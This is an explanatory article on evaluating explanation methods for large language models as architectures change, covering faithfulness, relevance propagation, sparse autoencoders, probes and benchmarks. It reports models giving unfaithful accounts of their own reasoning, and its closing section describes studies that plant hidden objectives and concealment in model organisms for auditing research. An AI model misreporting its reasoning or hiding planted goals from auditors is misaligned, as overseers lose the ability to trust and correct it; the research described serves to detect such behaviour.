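# Evaluating explanations of large language models while the models keep changing

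## What is being evaluated when a language model is explained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them. A training procedure sets these weights automatically, so nobody writes down the rules that the model follows. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a model and either an input or a pattern of behaviour, and return an account of why the model acted as it did. Evaluating an explanation means checking whether that account is right.

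Any evaluation of an explanation concerns one particular model, here called the target model. The target is a checkpoint, meaning one fixed set of trained weights. A product name such as ChatGPT is less precise, because the company can change the weights and keep the name. Developers also release new generations of models, usually with a changed architecture, new data or different training, and withdraw old ones. Much of the evidence about explanation methods therefore comes from models that their developers have since replaced.

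### Four kinds of explanation

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines feature attribution as giving each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. If a model gives the review "This is a great movie" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the probability falls to 0.60 when "great" is deleted, then "great" gets a score of 0.35. This simple method is called occlusion. Because words interact, the effect of removing two is not always the sum of the effects of removing each, so a method called LIME deletes many random subsets of words and fits a linear regression to the results. Gradient methods instead calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, which requires access to the network itself.

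A second family of methods looks at internal components. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and there are several ways to read them:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
- A *steering direction* is a pattern that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour one way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude was about to end a line of verse on "rabbit". The researchers injected the concept "green", and the line came out ending in "green".
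- A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features. It exists because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe how a second language model then labels a feature from the texts that activate it most, with a phrase such as "legal clauses".
- A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

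Methods that need weights or activations are white-box methods. The remaining two kinds of explanation need only the model's text.

A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of its own decision. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example in which a user asks ChatGPT whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film is positive. ChatGPT answers that it is and points to phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" and "expanded vision".

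Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, such as the intermediate steps of an arithmetic problem. The model uses this text when predicting its answer, so the text may help produce the answer, unlike a self-explanation written afterward, which cannot have influenced it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail on faithfulness, which is the extent to which it states the factors that determined the model's output, or on plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and the paper's definitions are now the usual ones.

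An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That explanation is plausible and correctly describes how to add two numbers, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't match what the researchers found the model doing. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) uses a separate term, truthfulness, for agreement with external facts, which helps distinguish correct arithmetic from a faithful account of the model's computation.

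The verdict of "unfaithful" depends on a second explanation, which is read from the model's internals and has its own weaknesses. The researchers study a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses and test them by suppressing features in the original model. This approach seems to me to avoid circularity only to the extent that these interventions succeed.

 

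Put more plainly, the charge of unfaithfulness is only as strong as those interventions.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

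Since nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and so will always be wrong somewhere.

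### The five parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation of an explanation has the same five parts:

- the **target model**, whose behaviour the explanation is about;
- the **explanation method**, which produces the account;
- the **reference answer**, the account that evaluators treat as correct;
- the **score**, a number for how well the explanation does against that reference;
- the **judge**, meaning the person, program or language model that assigns the score.

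Suppose the target model is RoBERTa, a language model from the late 2010s, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The explanation method is occlusion, and it picks out the word "great". The evaluator deletes "great" and records how far the probability of "positive" falls. This drop is the score, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, and the judge is a line of code that calculates it by subtraction.

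The reference answer is harder to find, because nobody has written one down. Evaluators instead assume that if the model relied on a word, removing it should change the prediction. Those who want an explicit reference can use the words that human readers marked as evidence, which DeYoung and colleagues collected for film reviews and six other datasets. A match with these markings shows that an explanation is plausible, as they say themselves, but not whether the model used those words. Evaluators can also use a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour.

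Free-text explanations often have no reference to be compared against. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test that doesn't need one, in which people read the explanation and try to predict what the model will do on other inputs. Language models can make the predictions instead of people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8%. This is decent evidence that self-explanations are informative, though a helpful explanation can still leave out much of what drove the decision.

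Using a language model as a judge brings in a second system that nobody fully understands. Feldhus and Kopf discuss a test in which GPT-4 read descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and predicted when each neuron would activate. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. A high score might reflect a good description or GPT-4's skill at guessing patterns.

### From classifiers to reasoning models

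*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) places RoBERTa in a period, roughly 2018 to 2021, when models of its type dominated applied language processing. Developers trained such a model on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of one task. Larger base models such as GPT-3 could instead perform a task given in a written prompt. Developers turned base models into assistants by training them on example instructions and responses, and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came later. They write a long chain of thought before responding, and their developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

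Nearly every part of the evaluation changes when the deletion test is run on ChatGPT instead of RoBERTa, as Huang and colleagues did with 100 film reviews.

The model being explained now depends on the prompt. ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it also had to explain its answer afterwards, and 85% when it had to explain before answering. Huang and colleagues concluded that each prompt in effect creates a different model, and they did not compare self-explanations between the two prompts that asked for them.

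The researchers could not use gradient methods on ChatGPT because OpenAI gave no access to the network. They also lacked token probabilities, so they had to use a confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote out as text, which tended to be a round number. Deleting a single word left this figure unchanged for 82.6% of words under the explain-first prompt and for 54.5% under the other prompt. In one review, confidence stayed at 0.80 after "greatest" and several other words were deleted. Deleting the top-ranked word reversed the verdict in 7 to 18% of cases, depending on prompt and method, compared with about 25% in earlier work on a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Many words tied for importance, so the first word to delete was often chosen at random.

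If deleting a word that an explanation marks as important doesn't change ChatGPT's prediction, the explanation may be wrong, or the word may have mattered and ChatGPT filled the gap from context. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training. They acknowledge that this can be read as evidence against the explanation, but they consider deletion tests unsuitable for such models. The assumption that deleting an important word changes the prediction, which served as the reference answer for RoBERTa, has therefore become doubtful, and the score alone cannot show whether the explanation or the test is at fault.

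A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought between reading the review and giving its verdict. Deleting "great" may change the chain of thought, the verdict, both or neither, and the evaluator has to decide which of them the explanation is about. Token probabilities, where available, are less useful than before, because once the model has written "so the review is positive", the probability of the label "positive" is close to 1 whatever the review contained. The evaluator must therefore generate the reasoning afresh many times to see the effect of one word. The length of the text is also a problem for white-box methods. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and chains of thought can be thousands of words long.

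The chain of thought is also a new candidate explanation, but its faithfulness varies. When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal features that matched its written steps. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of it.

Four things can change between one generation of models and the next. A new architecture may lack the component that an explanation method reads. New training data changes which concepts the model represents. Post-training, whether on human preferences or through reinforcement learning on correct answers, changes how the model writes about itself. Huang and colleagues suspect that post-training causes ChatGPT's round numbers, though they had no version without it to compare. Access may also widen or narrow, since a developer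 can publish the weights, provide token probabilities, or return only text.

### Three questions about a result

When someone reports that an explanation method works, a later reader may want to know any of three things, and evidence about one is of little help in judging the others.

*Can the result be repeated on the same checkpoint?* Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs, and different self-explanations, for identical input. A single run is therefore weak evidence. If the original study recorded only a product name, a later team may not know which checkpoint to test.

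The question of transfer is whether a result holds on another checkpoint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations became steadily more helpful as models got larger across six models of the Qwen 3 family, but it found no clear trend among proprietary models. A study confined to Qwen 3 would have misleadingly suggested a general law.

The ranking of explanation methods may not hold when the model changes. Someone who only has to choose between methods needs the best one to stay the best on a newer model, even if all the scores fall. Huang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will. On older classifiers, explanation methods usually differ clearly in their faithfulness scores, but on ChatGPT, occlusion, LIME and self-explanation scored close together. One measure was how often deleting the top-ranked word reversed the model's verdict. On this measure, self-explanation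 beat LIME by 0.16 to 0.13 under the explain-first prompt and lost by 0.07 to 0.10 under the other. With 100 reviews, each gap amounts to three reviews.

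## Explanation methods that depend on a model's architecture

Huang and colleagues could run occlusion and LIME on ChatGPT because both methods need only a prompt and an output. Most other explanation methods use values from inside the network, such as a gradient or the activations of one layer. Which values are available depends on the model's architecture, so a method may not work on the next generation of models if the architecture changes.

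Most of the methods introduced so far were developed on, or adapted to, one architecture, the transformer. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add their results to the stream: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The attention block consists of several heads running side by side. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token (the matrices Q, K and V) and combines them like this:

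$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The first equation compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The second uses these attention weights to average the values.

An explanation method relies on the model's architecture to define the quantity it measures and the components its explanations refer to. Often the method also has a part that researchers must train or derive again when the model changes.

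| Method | What it reads | What it names | What a new checkpoint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME | Outputs on altered inputs | Words or tokens | New runs only |
| Attention map | Attention weights | A head and a pair of tokens | New runs, if the model has attention |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | Tokens | New runs only |
| Relevance propagation | Activations and weights in every layer | Tokens, neurons, heads | Rules for any new type of layer |
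| Probe | Activations at one layer | A property, such as "plural" | A newly trained probe |
| Steering direction | Average activations at one layer | A direction | New averages |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer | A feature | A newly trained autoencoder and new labels |
| Circuit | Activations, and the effect of changing them | Heads, neurons or features, and their links | A new search |

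A new architecture can stop an explanation method from working in three ways. The method may be impossible to run because the model lacks a quantity it needs, such as attention weights in a layer without attention. It may run but return numbers that no longer mean what they used to, which is the worst case for users because they get no warning. Or the method may be sound, but nobody has written the software for the new model yet.

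### Attention maps and relevance propagation

Attention weights are the easiest quantity to read, but researchers doubted their value as explanations well before architectures changed. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows theoretically that small transformers processing nested brackets can solve the task equally well with many different attention patterns, so the pattern in one component may reveal little about how the whole model works. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) add in *AttnLRP* that an attention map ignores the feed-forward networks, where other researchers have located much of a model's factual knowledge.

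Attention rollout, which chains the attention maps of all layers, was tested by comparing two deletion runs, one removing the most relevant parts of the input first and the other the least relevant first. A good explanation gets a high score, and a random one scores about zero. Rollout scored 1.31 on a transformer that classifies images and −3.49 on Llama 2 with Wikipedia text, where random rankings scored −0.07. It ran on both models, but on Llama 2 the tokens it ranked lowest mattered more than the ones it ranked highest. The task differed as well as the model, so the architecture may not be the cause.

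Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses the whole network. It starts from the output score and passes it backward, layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. For an ordinary linear layer, neuron $i$ receives this share of the relevance $R_j$ of neuron $j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon} R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $w_{ji}$ the weight, $z_j$ the neuron's total, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a total of 10, and the neuron has relevance 5, the inputs receive relevance 3 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. Without it, a word could gain or lose relevance only because of the route its signal took.

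The rule above covers only linear layers, and a transformer has several other kinds. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP, originally designed for image classifiers, to score attention heads. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and normalization layers as the main reasons gradients are misleading in transformers. For attention, it treated the weights $A$ as constants, so that relevance flows only through the values.

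Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to pass through the attention weights too, and set out rules for three operations:

- **Softmax.** With inputs of zero, softmax still returns $1/N$ for each of its $N$ outputs, so part of the output belongs to no input. The rule $R_i = x_i(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j')$, where $s_i$ is the softmax output and $R'$ the relevance arriving from above, lets that part absorb some relevance.
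- **The product $AV$.** Both factors depend on the input, and neither has a better claim to the result, so each receives half the relevance.
- **Normalization.** The naive linear approximation loses almost all the relevance here. Ali and colleagues had already proposed passing it through unchanged, and Achtibat and colleagues showed that this shortcut follows from the same mathematical framework as their other rules.

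Even so, the rules for the transformer were incomplete. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions of LRP left out the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* then pointed out that existing versions ignored positional encoding, which represents word order, and that this omission breaks conservation. Researchers took years to find these gaps in the rules for a widely used architecture, so the first rules for a new one probably deserve some suspicion.

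Mamba is a test of that. It is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, updated at each token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The state $h_t$ has a fixed size however long the text is. The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ (this $A_t$ is unrelated to attention weights) depend on the current input, which lets the model keep information selectively.

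Basic LRP, which here amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, runs on Mamba without errors, but Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three places in the architecture where it fails to conserve relevance. The simplest is a gate that multiplies two signals that both depend on the same input $x$. If each signal is proportional to $x$, the product $y$ is proportional to $x^2$, and the gradient times the input is $2y$, so the gate doubles the relevance. They fix this by treating half of the product as a constant. In the other two places, an activation function and the state-space equations, they treat the input-dependent multipliers as constants.

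They then ran a similar deletion test on film reviews. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, plain LRP scored 0.877 and their version scored 1.978. Without the state-space correction, their version scored 0.577. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the advantage over plain LRP was smaller, with scores of 1.248 against 0.961 on the reviews and 5.397 against 5.199 on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. The corrections improved the score in every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied a lot.

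An explanation method's score can also differ between models with the same types of layers. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored 1.808 on the emotion tweets with the smaller Mamba and −1.852 with the larger one.

### When the software is missing

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes LxT, the software that accompanies AttnLRP. LxT supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and each model needed its own modified copy of the model code. A user with a different model would have to write another copy, even if that model used no new mathematics.

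DynamicLRP attaches rules to elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. New layers mostly recombine old operations, so the same rules should work for many architectures. The main obstacle is that software libraries store only the values needed to calculate gradients. The gradient of $a+b$ doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$, so the library discards both, but LRP needs them to split the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the split and continues down the network until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$.

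DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Mamba. This is good evidence that the software lag is avoidable, at least for models of up to about a billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because Lee and Millan Arias measured faithfulness on only two text models and two image models, none of them Mamba. A method can run on Mamba and still distribute relevance wrongly, as plain LRP did.

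### Circuits without attention heads

Researchers have often described circuits as sets of attention heads. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Feldhus and Kopf reproduce the circuit's diagram, which labels each class of heads with its function and uses arrows to show where each head reads (through its keys and values) and where it writes. The diagram makes sense because every head in GPT-2 has its own query, key and value weights. Three newer designs make such diagrams harder to interpret.

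In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory while the model generates text. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values in each layer, so four heads share each set. Researchers can still switch off one head's output, as *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did in models that include grouped-query ones, but they can no longer attribute a set of keys and values to a single head. They can give one head an altered copy of the keys during a run, but changing the weights that produce those keys affects every head in the group.

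In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one. A small trained router selects a few of them for each token. The model still has attention heads, but "the feed-forward network in layer 12" no longer refers to one fixed computation, and a neuron in one of that layer's experts does nothing for tokens routed to other experts. An explanation of the circuit therefore has to include the router's selection. Routing also complicates the usual experiment, in which researchers swap one name for another and compare activations, because the swap may send the token to different experts.

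A *state-space layer* has no heads that compare one token with another. It passes everything through the state $h_t$, so the sentence "this head looks back from the last word to Mary" has no direct equivalent. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, offer a partial substitute by reading Mamba's layers as a form of attention. Unrolling the state equations shows how. The contribution of an earlier token $s$ to the output at token $t$ is

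$$C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s$$

and the product in front of $x_s$ plays the part of an attention weight. This makes attention rollout possible on Mamba, where it scored 0.657 on the film reviews with the smaller model, below even plain LRP. So a quantity that was missing can be reconstructed, but the reconstruction inherits the doubts about attention as an explanation.

Researchers can build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of attention heads, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features don't depend on how a layer's computation is divided among heads or experts, but the autoencoder itself has to be trained for one checkpoint.

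### Sparse autoencoders and the cost of refitting

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers from one layer and rewrites it as $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes the features, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction in activation space that one feature stands for. Training minimises

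$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Designers also fix the length of the decoder's columns, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest features.

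Researchers can fit a sparse autoencoder to a transformer or a state-space model, because the method doesn't require attention or any other particular type of layer. However, a trained autoencoder depends on the checkpoint it was fitted to. Its weights correspond to particular coordinates at a particular layer, and a model trained from a new random start will arrange those coordinates differently. The old autoencoder won't run on a new model whose layers have a different width. If the width matches, it will run and return features with their old labels, and the first sign of a problem will be poor reconstruction, which researchers will notice only if they check for it. Reuse is most plausible between a model and a fine-tuned version of it.

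Refitting takes a lot of computation, mainly because of scale. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer's activations are 4,096 numbers wide. An autoencoder with 65,536 features for one layer has about 540 million weights, and a set covering every layer has about 17 billion, roughly twice as many as the model itself. To train these autoencoders, researchers have to run the model over a large body of text and collect its activations. They then have to label about 2.1 million features, which in practice takes millions of calls to another language model, plus more calls to test the labels.

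Few groups can repeat that for every release, so most researchers rely on public suites. In the studies that Feldhus and Kopf surveyed in 2025, these were mainly Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's autoencoders. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and none of the models named in the survey's list of autoencoder studies has more than 9 billion parameters. The choice of target model in this research therefore depends a good deal on which models already have public autoencoders.

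Whether a sparse autoencoder is worth training depends on the research question. Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A probe on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 4,100 weights, and anyone with labelled examples can retrain it with little compute. But an autoencoder may find features that the researcher didn't think to look for, which a probe can't do.

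### Transformer methods on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, which both carry a fixed-size state from token to token. Their best comparison pairs Mamba 2.8b with BTLM 3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They also compared RWKV 7b with Llama 2 7b chat, but those models differ in training as well as architecture.

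Paulo and colleagues first tested *steering* on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations for answers that showed it and for answers that didn't, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 on Mamba and about 0.2 on BTLM, and steering had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model. They also steered the recurrent state, which a transformer lacks. Steering RWKV with a vector built from "Use French" minus "Write in English" made it respond to an English request with a French story about a dog.

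The *tuned lens* trains a small linear translator for each layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens, a simpler version, skips the translator and applies the model's own output matrix directly. In Mamba's early layers it mostly returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens. Sharing the matrix is a design choice unrelated to recurrence, but it would have misled a user who expected early guesses at the next word.

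To test probes, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard questions with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and difference-of-means probes averaged 0.78 and 0.75. Scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 for sentiment and 0.49 for modular arithmetic. A related method for detecting Bob prompts as anomalies did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

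All three methods use the residual stream, which Mamba, RWKV and transformers all have, and this probably explains why the methods carried over so well. Paulo and colleagues did not try circuit methods, which depend much more on the parts that differ between these architectures. Their results support optimism about probes and steering on new architectures but provide little evidence about other explanation methods.

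### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Occlusion, LIME and self-explanations do not depend on a model's architecture. A researcher can apply the same deletion test to a transformer, a mixture-of-experts model or Mamba without knowing which one it is, as long as the developer still provides a usable output. This is an advantage when comparing generations of models, because at least the procedure stays the same.

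Deleting each token of a 2,000-token prompt in turn takes 2,000 runs of the model, while relevance propagation needs only one forward and one backward pass. The altered prompts are also often unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handled the original.

The larger drawback of methods that ignore a model's architecture is that they don't show how the model computes its answer. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a simple stand-in model of the kind LIME fits cannot explain the hidden representations of the model it imitates. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, deleting either number would have changed the answer however the model did the sum. Occlusion would therefore have given both numbers a high score, and with only those scores, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the model's account of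 its method.

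## Reference answers for testing explanations

To score an explanation, an evaluator needs something to compare it with, but nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's behaviour. Even a successful intervention may not reveal it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that several features can each seem to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism. In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine article, and a single neuron determines the article. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. But the model is biased if the neuron responds to the profession, and may not be if it responds to the person's stated gender. Only inputs that break the pattern,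 such as a male nurse, can distinguish the two explanations.

Evaluators pick cases where they have some independent reason to think they know the answer. They have used the reasons people give, small networks built to a known design, tasks whose intermediate steps are known, and models with a planted behaviour. Each of these relies on an assumption about the target model that can stop being true with a new generation of models.

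### Human reasons

Besides the words that readers marked for ERASER, evaluators can use the written explanations in e-SNLI (2018), a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For "A man plays guitar on stage" and "A man is asleep", an annotator might write that nobody can play the guitar while sleeping.

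Using human explanations as reference answers assumes that a model which gives the right label does so for the same reason a person would. This assumption is known to fail for natural language inference models. Lee and colleagues recount that models can predict the label in popular datasets for this task from just one sentence of the pair, by picking up on regularities in how the annotators wrote. The human explanation compares the two sentences, so it is the wrong reference for such a model, and an explanation method that correctly pointed to one sentence alone would receive a lower score.

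A new generation of models changes the assumption in two ways. First, a classifier fine-tuned on an inference dataset learns that dataset's shortcuts, while a chat model that answers from a prompt was trained differently and may rely on other shortcuts or none. The same amount of agreement with human reasons can therefore mean different things for the two models. Second, chat models write their own explanations, and their training pushes them toward text that people find convincing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful but would have matched a human reference almost perfectly.

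### Circuits built in advance

If researchers build the network themselves, they know how it works. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, is a compiler for transformers. The user writes a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, and Tracr sets the weights of a small transformer to run it. The evaluator then knows which attention heads and feed-forward networks carry out each step, and can check whether a circuit-finding method finds them.

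The weights that Tracr produces look nothing like learned ones. Each component does one tidy job, so a method might succeed on a compiled network and fail on a trained one. InterpBench (2024) therefore trains its networks by gradient descent, while forcing them to follow a known program. The central operation is a swap. Take two inputs, $b$ and $s$, and require that

$$M(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)) = P(b;\; v \leftarrow v(s))$$

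Here $M$ is the network's output, $h$ the activations of one component, $P$ the program's output and $v$ the program variable the component is supposed to hold. Copying the component's activations from the run on $s$ into the run on $b$ must change the network's output exactly as copying the variable would change the program's. Training penalises any mismatch. It also penalises components outside the intended circuit if swapping their activations affects the output, since otherwise the network could compute part of its output there.

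These reference answers stay correct, so anyone can rerun the test on the same weights years later. Their weakness is that the networks are small transformers that each do one simple task. Relying on them assumes that a method that finds a built-in circuit will also find a learned one in a model thousands of times larger, and this assumption is even less certain for a new architecture. Tracr compiles to attention heads and feed-forward networks, so someone would have to write another compiler to test methods for Mamba. The swap procedure should adapt more easily, because it only needs components whose activations researchers can replace. A failure on these networks is probably more informative than a success, because a method that can't find a deliberately built circuit is unlikely to find one that training produced.

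### Tasks with known intermediate steps

The same swap can test explanations of ordinary pretrained models, as long as the evaluator knows what information the model must be tracking. RAVEL (2024) uses facts about entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. The explanation method has to find the part of the activations that holds one of these attributes. The evaluator copies that part from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris" and asks which country Paris is in. If the method found the right part, the model should answer "Japan" but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Without the language check, a method could score well by swapping everything the model represents about the city.

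The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) combines tests of this kind with tests of circuit discovery. On ordinary models, the circuit tests measure how well the model still performs when everything outside the proposed circuit is disabled, so the reference is the model's own behaviour rather than a list of correct components.

In the tests on variables, the evaluator chooses a variable and assumes that the model uses it. This assumption can be wrong even for two-digit addition. Schoolchildren learn to carry a 1, so whether there is a carry is a natural variable to look for, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its two parallel paths, appeared to add without carrying. A method that correctly found no carry variable in such a model would get a low score. The evaluator would see only that the swap failed, and could not tell from that whether the method was bad or the variable was badly chosen.

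Evaluators therefore need to check the variable again on every new checkpoint. They also need a model that can do the task, which ties older, easier tasks to older, smaller models. A reasoning model that writes "carry the 1" in its chain of thought may rely on that text, and much less on representing the step in the activations that the benchmark examines.

### Models with planted behaviours

Evaluators can test an explanation method on a full-sized chat model by using a model organism, a model in which researchers have planted a behaviour. They check whether someone who doesn't know about the behaviour can discover it with the method. Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model further on data that is almost all about the behaviour.

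Early results were encouraging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game, run by Marks and others, in which three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) used a language model instead of human teams and reported even better results on 33 model organisms, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

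Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original. They ran both on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, computed the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to steer its output. One organism had trained only on sequences of numbers, but this still gave it a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

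An investigating agent (GPT-5) with these results and five prompts to send to the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms. An agent without access to the activations identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the organisms were unrealistically easy, and tested this by removing the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activations. The models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. Because every training example concerned the same topic, the models had learned to represent that topic all the time. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none. Mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that no agent's average grade exceeded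 2 out of 5. So the 91% seems to be better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about how well the method would work on a behaviour that arose in normal training.

Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately varied the training. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained separate models on example conversations that showed it and on documents that described a fictional model with it. They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, which gives 56 models. The harsher way treated a model's earlier confessions as examples to avoid. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with one extra tool at a time and made ten guesses.

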